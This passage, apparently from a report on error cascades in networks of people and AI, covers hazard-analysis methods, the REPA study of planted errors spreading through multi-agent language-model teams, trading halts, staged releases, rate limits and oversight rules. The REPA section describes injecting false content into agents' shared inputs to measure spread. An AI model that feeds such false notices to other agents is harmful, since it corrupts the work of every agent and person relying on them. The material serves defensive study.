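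Predictions about repeated failures did poorly too. SPAR-H lets analysts raise the estimated probability of an error if another person has already made a related one. At its "high" level of dependence, a miss rate of p becomes (1 + p) / 2, so the crew leader's 70% would become 85%. Whaley and colleagues say that such dependence usually comes from a mistaken view of the situation that persists from one step to the next. This could easily happen if the dispatcher and the crew leader relied on the same risk score.

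But new information can break the dependence between one error and the next. In the Halden simulator, every crew that failed to start emergency cooling by an early deadline still started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most analysts had greatly overestimated how much the first failure would raise the chance of a second.

### STPA and actions that come too late

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines how a system is controlled instead of starting from failures. Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what feedback comes back, and ask how each order could be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons someone might give an unsafe order or a safe one might not take effect.

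For the dispatcher's power to move a caller up or down the list, STPA's four standard questions could give these answers:

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The dispatcher leaves a caller who has stopped breathing low on the list |
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The dispatcher moves a correctly ranked caller down |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The dispatcher moves the caller up after the nearest ambulance has left for someone else |
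| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The dispatcher keeps an ambulance reserved after the patient no longer needs it |

A late action is easy to miss in a fault tree that lists broken parts and wrong decisions. Suppose a caller describes mild chest pain and the software gives a low score. The dispatcher confirms it and sends the nearest ambulance elsewhere. A minute later the patient collapses, the software raises the score and the dispatcher responds at once. Each decision was right given the information available at the time, but help arrives late because no ambulance is nearby.

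Similarly, an analyst studying the Überlingen collision might have found nothing wrong with either the controller's order or the collision-avoidance system's orders when looking at them separately. Analysts using STPA examine what happens when one controller gives an order while another gives a different one. The diagram can also show where feedback is missing, such as between an ambulance's log and the route planner.

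An analyst could add any of these problems to a fault tree after thinking of them, so the two methods work well together. Suppose an analyst using STPA identifies late corrections as a problem, then finds from records that a quarter of the dispatcher's corrections come too late to change which ambulance goes. The effective catch rate would then fall from 60% to 45%, and the first path in the event tree would grow from 2.8% to 3.85% of calls.

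STPA can't supply the figure of one quarter. It produces long lists of problems without showing which are common, and it can miss a problem if the diagram is wrong or the analysts lack imagination.

### Tracing hazards in human-AI teams

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) adapt this kind of analysis to AI in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. They want designers to look for failures of human-AI teams early in a project, which engineers call "left shifting" because it moves testing towards the start of the timeline.

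One method begins with a diagram of what the person and the AI system each observe, conclude, decide and do. Analysts find every point where information passes between the two and go through a list of possible failures, adapted to the particular system. They then trace each failure back to its possible causes and forward to its effects. The questions about the AI system include whether small changes in its input cause large changes in its output, and whether it reports the uncertainty of its output.

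The worked example is an imaginary air traffic control system in which AI suggests the order of landings. An aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, and the controller can't understand the AI system's suggestion in time. The team traced this problem backwards to two possible causes. The data may have been at the edge of what the system was designed for, or the suggested order may have kept changing in response to small changes in the data. Tracing forwards, they found that after several such episodes the controller might either ignore the system even when it is right or follow it without understanding it.

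An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. A busy controller missed a chance to bring in an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency. The example shows that the method can produce sensible questions, but the researchers did not test whether it finds more real problems than STPA. They also give no fixed procedure for the tracing and leave a separate set of questions about timing for future work.

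The taxonomy that Ahmed and colleagues published in August 2026 covers a longer period. It divides work with AI into four stages: allocating tasks, working together, giving feedback and long-term adoption. Across these stages, it groups risks into six clusters: misplaced trust, mental workload, unclear responsibility, loss of skill, conflicting goals and anxiety about AI. Ahmed and colleagues also propose how one risk could lead to another. For example, checking AI output could tire people, who then trust it too readily, lose practice and depend on it even more.

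The taxonomy is useful for predicting the side effects of a remedy. A manager might add a detailed explanation to every risk score so that dispatchers can spot mistakes. If the explanations take too long to read, dispatchers may check less and accept more. The taxonomy would prompt the manager to consider this side effect, but Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the strength and direction of most of its links are untested. Like STPA and the left-shifting method, it organises hazards but does not measure how often they occur.

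### Predicting spread from measured responses

REPA, a method from November 2026, starts by measuring how much an error changes each agent's input and output. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran teams of AI agents twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error. Another AI model compared the two runs and scored the changes separately for four kinds of problem: factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance.

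From these scores, the researchers estimated two things about each agent:

change in input = A × (planted error and changes in earlier agents' messages)

change in output = M × (change in input)

A describes how the planted error and the earlier messages combine in what the agent reads. M describes how much of the change the agent passes on. Both are matrices (grids of numbers) because one kind of problem can lead to another, as when an irrelevant passage leads an agent to state a false fact.

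With only one kind of problem and a simple chain, the prediction is a product. If three agents pass on 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 of a change, 0.36 of it reaches the end. If the paths split and rejoin, the contributions add up. For example, two agents that each pass on half of a change, to a final agent that passes on 0.6 of what it gets from each, produce a total of 0.6. The general formula is

predicted change in the final answer = C × (I + W + W² + … + W^L) × M × B × z

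z is the planted error, B shows where it enters, and M now covers the processing by all the agents. W carries a change from one agent to the next. I covers the case with no further links, W² covers paths with two links, and L is the number of links in the longest path. C selects the final answer. Repeated rounds of discussion count as further steps.

The main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. It covered six workflows, including a chain, a debate and a vote, on three Qwen models. The researchers ranked the test conditions by how strongly a planted error affected the final answer and compared this with the predicted ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Direct regression, which estimates the error's effect on the final answer without accounting for the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

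REPA was much better at ranking conditions than at predicting the size of the effect. Its rank correlation averaged 0.81 across ten task settings, but ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Its average error was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than 0.25 for direct regression. REPA can therefore help a designer choose which of two layouts to investigate first, but it isn't accurate enough to predict how often either will fail.

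In the experiments, the damage also depended on how many agents received the error at the start. The teams' average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents that read the shared input received the same planted error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when a single agent received it. A designer who tests a team by misleading one agent at a time could therefore badly underestimate the danger of a false notice that all the agents read.

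REPA can also help find a faulty agent. When the researchers disabled an agent in advance, a version of the method identified it in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most. They always disabled the first agent, so the result doesn't show how well the method finds faults in other agents.

The scores are uncertain. In a separate check, the scoring model agreed well with two stronger AI models on factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect) but less well on invented content (0.60). The prediction tests used an earlier scoring procedure that this check did not cover. Because the method follows a planted error, it does not measure how often agents make mistakes of their own. Yu and colleagues stress that their scores are not failure probabilities.

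### Measuring people in the same way

REPA needs about 100 pairs of runs for a reasonably stable estimate of each agent. An AI agent can answer the same question twice with no memory of the first attempt, but a person will remember it. To test people, researchers would have to give similar cases to different people, or leave a long gap between attempts, and would then measure a typical person instead of one particular dispatcher.

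Catch rates are hard to measure mainly because the planted errors should be rare. Estimating a catch rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 planted errors. If half the cases contain one, a dispatcher who spends three minutes on each case could finish in about nine hours. But errors this frequent would probably keep people unusually alert. With one error in 50 cases, the same test would take 4,600 cases, or 230 hours, for each time limit.

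*Reliability or ethics* (Söffker and Shyshova, 2025) reports an experiment that partly makes such a measurement. People had 5 to 10 seconds to recognise objects in traffic scenes. In one version, AI marked the objects first and people could correct it. Of 3,390 results, they accepted 295 wrong ones, corrected 496 and changed another 386 to a wrong answer. The counts don't show how often the AI had been right in those 386 cases, so the share of its errors that people corrected could be anywhere from 42%, if it was wrong in all of them, to 63%, if it was right in all of them.

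When the AI marked first, the final error rate fell from 22% with a 6-second limit to 18% with a 10-second limit. People may have caught more errors when they had more time, but the published counts combine all the time limits, so they can't be used to confirm this.

The experiment also shows that comparisons between people and AI can easily go wrong. Söffker and Shyshova conclude that the AI alone did best, with an error rate of 11.3%. That figure comes from a standard score for object detection, but judging by the correction counts, the AI was wrong in 23% to 35% of the results that people reviewed. The two measures are not comparable, so the claim that people made the results worse is doubtful.

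To use such measurements in a model like REPA, researchers would need a separate estimate for each time limit, and preferably others for people who are tired or have a long queue. They would also need to record each person's judgment before showing them the AI system's answer. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the person had caught an error or disagreed by chance.

### Simulating people, AI and deadlines together

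Simulation can show effects that depend on the order of events. Suppose a dispatcher receives 10 new cases an hour. Working carefully, they complete 12 an hour, of which 5% come back because of a mistake, so 11.4 are resolved for good and any backlog shrinks. When more than six cases are waiting, the dispatcher hurries and completes 14 an hour, but 30% come back. Only 9.8 are resolved for good, so the backlog grows.

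If a brief surge leaves five cases waiting, the backlog clears in under four hours, but if it leaves seven, the backlog never clears, even after calls return to their normal rate. An ordinary event tree would not show this because its branches never lead back to an earlier step.

A convincing simulation of an urgent decision network would need people, AI, deadlines and a check against real groups. Each of the four examples in this table lacks at least one of these.

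| Simulation | People | AI | Time limit | Check against real mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, adoption in school networks | Estimated from real choices | Estimated from language models | None | None |
| Turan, approval of an agent's actions | Assumed fatigue curve | Risk scores partly from a real model | None, only a count of reviews | None |
| Paliskara and colleagues, shared resources | Simulated users | Real agents | Deadlines in simulated time | None |
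| Lu and colleagues, judging news stories | Simple rule for weighing evidence | One fixed verdict | None | 480 real sequences of judgements |

Nuclear engineers have gone further in simulating how an operator's situation changes during an emergency. Park, Boring and Ulrich describe part of HUNTER, a framework for such simulations that uses SPAR-H's eight factors. In principle, such a model could raise a person's error rate as a deadline approaches and lower it afterwards. But Herberger and Boring point out that SPAR-H's numbers are meant for whole tasks and may not apply to the small steps in a simulation.

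Matching past averages would be a weak test of any such model, because many different rules can produce the same average. A better test would be to measure each node separately, predict how the whole network will perform under a time limit not used to fit the model, and then run the network with real people. REPA passed a similar test for AI agents, without a deadline, when it predicted the results for new questions. For the dispatcher's queue, the model would have to predict roughly how large a surge would stop the backlog from clearing.

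## Ways to limit cascades

Once engineers have found where a cascade could start, they can slow the network down at that point, limit how much one error can affect, help people catch more errors, or train people for when something goes wrong. All of these measures take time or money, and some create new ways for the network to fail.

### Trading halts and price bands

Stock exchanges buy time with circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause or cut off trading when a measurement crosses a set limit. The American market-wide rules compare the S&P 500 share index with its close on the previous day. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives the thresholds:

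| Fall in the index | Length of the halt | When it can happen |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day |
| 13% | At least 15 minutes | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m., once a day |
| 20% | Rest of the day | Any time |

For single shares, the exchanges use price bands, which block trades too far from the average price of the previous five minutes. The limit is 5% for shares in the main indexes and 10% for most others, with wider bands for shares priced at $3 or less, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). If a share has averaged $25, a 5% band allows trades only between $23.75 and $26.25. When offers reach the edge of the band, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel them. If they don't, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

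In 2025, shares reached the edge of their price bands 97,195 times, but trading paused only 10,763 times, so traders usually cleared the orders within 15 seconds. If these bands had existed in 2010, nobody could have sold ordinary shares for a penny during the Flash Crash. The counts don't show how many pauses prevented real harm, and the committee that published these figures represents the organisations that run the scheme.

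Major American exchanges scheduled overnight trading to begin at 9 p.m. on 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Few people trade at night, so prices can jump more easily. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved looser price limits for these hours, set 20% or more from recent prices, with no automatic pause. An exchange can halt a share it lists, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the night.

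The exchanges accept that even these bands could stop some prices from reflecting real news, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). They plan to collect data and replace the bands with a more permanent version.

### The halts of March 2020

The market-wide rules had stopped trading only once before March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 set them off four times in ten days.

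| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Fall by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. According to the report, price swings soon shrank after trading resumed, to a level typical of the turbulent spring of 2020. Individual stocks still hit their own price limits, but mostly because prices were rising.

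The group consisted of exchanges and the industry's own regulator, with advisers from trading firms. It could not observe what the market would have done without a halt. Prices tend to be most erratic just after the opening, and three of the halts came within the first six minutes, so much of the calm that followed would probably have come anyway.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed effects from the same halts. Right after trading resumed, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. If halts are meant to bring back buyers, this increase in trading and buying is better evidence that they work than the later calm is.

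### The magnet effect

Critics worry that traders will rush to sell before a trading halt locks them in, which makes the halt more likely. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled this magnet effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Investors can't sell during a halt, whatever news arrives, so they want to hold fewer shares as one approaches. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer.

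The risk of a halt and the selling it prompts form a feedback loop like those between trading programs. Suppose each rise of 1 percentage point in the chance of a halt prompts enough selling to raise the chance by another half a point. Bad news that would otherwise have raised the chance by 10 points then raises it by 20, because 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20.

The team compared the model with trading in E-Mini futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that volatility rose as the market neared a circuit breaker's threshold, and rose faster close to it. This pattern fits the model, but a market that has already fallen 6% may be volatile even without a circuit breaker. The researchers could isolate the breaker's effect in the model by removing it, which they couldn't do in the real market.

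The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, found that traders did the opposite in March 2020, holding back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The WFE has an interest in this finding because its members run circuit breakers, and four halts are a small sample. They are also a poor test, because traders can hardly rush to beat a halt that comes one second after the opening.

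The clearest failure was in China, which introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with a 5% threshold in January 2016. It stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a sign of the magnet effect in a few Chinese shares that reached their own price limits. By one measure, the pull towards these limits was six times as strong when the index was about 3% from the market-wide threshold.

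Hui Chen told Vereckey that a circuit breaker's threshold should be wide compared with a market's ordinary volatility, and that regulators should look for signs of disorder as well as falling prices. Chen saw no obvious disorder before the American trading halts of 2020. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* supports part of this advice in theory, because in its model the magnet effect is weaker when a halt depends on volatility instead of price.

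A trading halt gives people time to think, but prices will keep falling if investors still want to sell afterwards. South Korea's halts in 2026 show this limit. Its rule stops trading for 20 minutes if the KOSPI index stays more than 8% down for a full minute (Herald Business, *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone*, 2026). The one-minute condition prevents halts over momentary dips. By 13 July the rule had stopped the market seven times that year, more than in all its previous history, and the market no longer reliably rebounded the next day (Financial News, *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year*, 2026). Another halt followed on 28 July (Financial News, *'Black Tuesday' KOSPI Falls More Than 9%, Retreats to the 6,100 Level*, 2026).

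Breeden raised a market-wide limit on faulty AI models as a research question. Such a limit could also have a magnet effect if trading programs learn to anticipate it.

### Releasing software in stages

In a staged release, engineers install a change on a few machines and extend it to the rest only if those machines keep working. With automatic rollback, monitoring software compares the error rate before and after the change and restores the old version if errors rise too much.

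A larger trial is more likely to reveal a fault. Suppose a faulty patch crashes 1 machine in 100 each day. The chance of seeing at least one crash on n machines in a day is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 40% for 50 machines and 95% for 300. A subtle fault in an AI system takes much longer to find. If a new version ranks 13% of emergency calls wrongly instead of 10%, a centre needs nearly 1,800 calls with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Someone also has to work out which rankings were wrong.

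On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its Windows customers at once, without first trying it on a small group. About 8.5 million machines crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The company then promised to release such updates in stages.

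Installing new code in stages helps only if the code does real work during the trial. According to the SEC's order on Knight Capital, the firm installed its new code on a few servers at a time, but the code had no customer orders to handle until 1 August, so four days of installation revealed nothing. Knight then made matters worse by rolling back to the old version, which contained the dangerous code.

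The main drawback is delay. A security patch that waits for a three-day trial leaves most machines open to attack for three more days. Rollback also restores only the software, so it can't undo a trade or recover the time a patient lost while an ambulance went to the wrong address.

### Limiting how far an error can reach

A rate limit caps how much a system can do before a person looks. The most harm it can do in that time is

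actions allowed per minute × minutes until someone intervenes × harm per action

If a rate limit lets an AI agent move only one ambulance every ten minutes without approval, a dispatcher who takes half an hour to notice a fault will find at most three ambulances in the wrong place. Knight's account limit could have worked this way if it had blocked orders. A rate limit becomes a drawback in a real disaster, when the agent may have good reason to move ten ambulances at once.

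Separating parts of a network also limits the spread of errors. In the model from *From Spark to Fire*, ten AI agents that all read each other's messages have a feedback measure ρ of 9. With a transmission rate of 0.1, they must drop a false claim at a rate above 90% per round to stop it from growing. Splitting them into two separate groups of five lowers ρ to 4 and the threshold to 40%. The paper's own defence screens messages instead, which keeps the agents connected but adds a minute or two to each run.

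Separating systems stops both errors and corrections from spreading. The analyst's note about the school in Minab, for example, was in a tool that had no link to the target database. It might be more useful to let warnings pass between systems but block automatic actions. An ambulance crew could then tell every planning agent that a bridge was open, but no agent could reroute another's ambulances.

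The last resort is a fallback mode that works without AI. Dispatchers, for example, might return to printed question cards and a fixed set of priorities. The fallback protects against a fault in the AI system only if it uses different data and equipment, and if people can still do the work. In Zurich, the backup phone line was faulty when the controller needed it.

A fallback also needs enough staff. The Swedish dispatchers took about twice as long to choose a patient without the software's help. Suppose 10 cases arrive each hour, and a dispatcher completes 12 an hour with AI and 8 without. Switching the AI off makes the queue grow by 2 cases an hour. A centre that wants to use its fallback more than briefly therefore needs extra staff on call or a rule for handling some cases more simply.

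### When safeguards add failures

Perrow objected to adding ever more protection to complex systems because each safeguard is another part that can fail or interact unexpectedly with the rest. Several accidents support this objection. The Patriot launchers were on standby as a precaution, and the order that took them off standby caused the system to fire. At Überlingen, the collision-avoidance system and the controller's order would each probably have prevented the accident without the other.

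The halts of 2020 had smaller problems of this kind. CME, which runs the E-Mini market, did not receive the automatic halt signal. Its staff listened to a conference call with the stock exchanges and manually halted trading about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays, and CME did not cancel the trades. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts. The MWCB Working Group also recommended a second, independent calculation of the S&P 500, since every market-wide halt depends on that index.

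False alarms also do harm. Suppose a serious failure happens once in ten years, and a safeguard stops 90% of such failures but also shuts the service down by mistake twice a year. It prevents 0.09 failures a year, so it is worthwhile only if a serious failure does more than about 22 times as much harm as a mistaken shutdown (2 / 0.09). This is easily true for an exchange or a nuclear plant, but it may not be for an ambulance service, where an hour's shutdown can kill people.

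The objection that safeguards add new ways to fail is strongest against those that can issue their own orders or change what another system does. A simple cap on order size adds far fewer ways to fail.

### Judging before seeing the AI's advice

People can also keep the network as it is and try to catch more of its errors. The best-tested way is to have each person record their own answer before seeing the AI's. In Yan's study, trainee teachers who did this had nearly twice the odds of answering correctly when the AI's advice was misleading.

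Having people answer before they see the AI's advice seems to help even under time pressure. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people who answered first followed bad advice less often than people who saw the advice with the puzzle. The difference was 5 percentage points without a timer and 15 with one. But the timer only suggested a time limit. Under a strict deadline, writing down a first answer might leave too little time to compare it with the AI's.

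The measure also wastes any head start the AI has. Hiding the Copenhagen software's alert until the dispatcher had decided would have lost its lead of about 20 seconds. A compromise would be to show the most urgent alerts immediately and hold back the rest.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes people who never look at the evidence against a machine's advice from people who see it and follow the machine anyway. It cites a simulated engine fire in which 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine on the advice of an automated checklist, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

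Jovchevski and colleagues propose deliberate friction, including "reflection machines" that make users think about advice before they accept it. In *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn (2026) suggest that prompts to question a machine may be especially valuable when time is short. They also want such aids to demand as little extra effort as possible, which conflicts with prompting users to question the machine. Their guidelines come from a literature review and two expert workshops, so they include no measurements of how long a prompt takes or how many errors it catches.

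### Dates and sources on data

A date and a source on each record can help people and AI systems notice errors they would otherwise pass on. If each report included its source, the agent that summarises the ambulance log could see that its three reports of a closed bridge all come from one notice.

Some kinds of records become doubtful faster than others. If road closures last two days on average and end at random, the chance that one is still in force after a week is e^(−7/2), or about 3%. If 1 military site in 1,000 becomes civilian each year, a ten-year-old "military" label is still right 99% of the time. That is good enough for many purposes, but a 1% chance of hitting a civilian building is a serious risk in a missile strike. A record's expiry date should therefore depend on what people will use it for.

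Warnings alone may do little. Commanders reportedly approved old target records before the Minab strike despite automatic alerts, and in the intensive-care experiment, notes that contradicted the AI's prediction did not stop nurses from following it. A stricter system would block an expired record until someone had rechecked it. Maven has reportedly taken a step toward this by reviewing the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. The drawback of blocking is that thousands of records can expire together, creating a backlog for the people who recheck them.

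### Ten reviews for a hundred cases

When reviewers can't check everything, which cases they choose matters a great deal. Suppose an AI system has handled 100 cases and a reviewer has time to check 10. The harm scores in this example are in arbitrary units.

| Type of case | Number | Chance that the AI is wrong | Harm from an uncaught error | Expected harm per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 5 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
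| Uncertain | 15 | 40% | 5 | 2 |
| Routine | 80 | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |

Without review, the total expected harm is 170. Suppose the reviewer catches 60% of the errors in the cases they review, makes no correct answers wrong, and finishes before the deadline.

| How the reviewer chooses | Average errors caught | Average harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.66 | 10.2 |
| Cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong | 2.4 | 12 |
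| Cases with the highest expected harm | 1.8 | 66 |

Reviewers who choose cases by expected harm check all 5 dangerous cases and 5 uncertain ones. They catch fewer errors than if they chose the cases most likely to be wrong, but prevent more than five times as much harm. A manager who judged reviewers by the number of errors they found would push them towards the method that prevents less harm.

If reviews take different amounts of time, the reviewer should rank cases by harm avoided per minute of review. Here, reviewing a dangerous case avoids 12 units of harm on average and reviewing an uncertain one avoids 1.2, so the dangerous case should come first unless it takes more than ten times as long. If a case's deadline will pass before the review ends, reviewing it avoids no harm, however dangerous the case is.

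The method depends on good estimates. If the AI system is confidently wrong about some routine cases, nobody will review them. Giving two of the ten reviews to randomly chosen routine cases can reveal such mistakes, and it reduces the harm avoided only from 66 to 64.2. After 50 such batches, the reviewer will have checked 100 routine cases. They will have found about 3 errors if the estimated error rate of 5% is correct, but about 9 if the true rate is 15%, which is enough to suggest that the estimates are wrong.

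When AI agents work as a team, someone also has to be responsible for looking for problems. The safety lead in *Aligning AI Teams* had this job and clearly helped on one of the two programming tasks.

### Drills and crew training

Practice can reveal faults before an emergency. While preparing for a 2019 test of the American market-wide trading halts, the exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening the day after a 20% fall, and that a data system would have rejected some closing prices during a halt. They fixed both problems in March 2020, the month of the first real halts in more than 22 years. Some trading firms must now take part in a yearly test, according to MIAX Pearl Equities' *Market Wide Circuit Breaker Testing and Member Designation Standards* (2026), a notice from one exchange.

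Shares reopened fastest after the fourth trading halt of 2020. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group thinks experience with the earlier three may have helped, although prices also fell more gradually that day.

Airlines began training crews to work together around 1980, after accidents in which someone in the cockpit had noticed a problem but the captain did not act on it. In this training, called crew resource management, crews practise speaking up, dividing tasks and confirming orders aloud. It addresses breakdowns like the one on Air France 447, where the copilots could not tell the returning captain what they had done.

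Hospitals have adopted similar training, and Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) measured its effect in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*. Over the study period, the yearly death rate among surgical patients fell by 18% at 74 American veterans' hospitals with the training and by 7% at 34 that had not yet received it. But the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate, 17 per 1,000 operations compared with 15, and both groups ended at 14, so some of the larger fall may be a return to normal. The training also did not involve AI, so it is reasonable to hope that it would help teams that include AI, but the study did not test this.

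Neerincx and colleagues recommend preparing "plays", a term from sport for a coordinated action that everyone has rehearsed. An ambulance service, for example, might have a play for when its AI system fails during a surge of calls. A dispatcher would announce it by name, and everyone would know which tasks to drop and who decides. Rehearsal takes staff away from work, and a play can mislead people if the emergency only looks like the one they practised.

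Crews also need to agree in advance which order to obey when two conflict, and nearly all of them have to follow that rule. In the simple model of the Überlingen collision, the chance that both aircraft descend is still 9% when 90% of crews obey the collision-avoidance system, and falls to 1% only when 99% do. For AI agents, a workable rule might let anyone stop an agent's action but only one named person restart it.

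### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including software that ranks emergency calls or sends out ambulances. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

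These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most stand-alone systems, but an amendment postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that explain how to comply.

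The Act sets no minimum catch rate or review time. A dispatcher who understands automation bias may still have only 20 seconds to judge an alert. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors made under an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias, because the fault lies in how others use the system. A rule that dealt only with overseers' awareness of the bias would not address workload. The Act's requirement of effective oversight could cover it, depending on how standards define "effective" and how courts interpret it.

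When software identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, the Act usually requires two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This is a stronger safeguard, but both people check a match from the same software, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The Act does not cover AI systems used only for military purposes.

### When a pause is worth its cost

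A pause to check a decision is worthwhile if

p × c × H > D

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, c is the chance that the check catches the error in time, H is the harm an uncaught error would do and D is the harm from the delay.

Suppose a dispatcher could spend one more minute checking whether a patient is in cardiac arrest. The delay would lower the survival chance of a patient in arrest by 5 percentage points, a wrong decision would lower it by 30 points, and the check would catch 60% of errors. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 28%, since 5 / (0.6 × 30) = 0.28. For a stable patient who would lose only 0.1 points in that minute, the threshold is about 0.6%. Whether the check helps or harms therefore depends partly on how much the patient would lose by waiting.

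D includes harm to everyone else who has to wait. If five more callers are in the queue and each would lose 1 point in that minute, D rises from 5 to 10 and the threshold from 28% to 56%. In a market halt, part of the harm falls on people who need to sell for ordinary reasons. During the rush to fix software flaws in November 2026, the harm from waiting was the risk of an attack, while the harm from haste was an outage.

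People can sometimes avoid choosing between speed and checking by acting first and checking afterwards. A dispatcher can send the nearest ambulance, keep questioning the caller and redirect the crew on the way. The patient loses no time, but the ambulance is unavailable to anyone else while the dispatcher checks.
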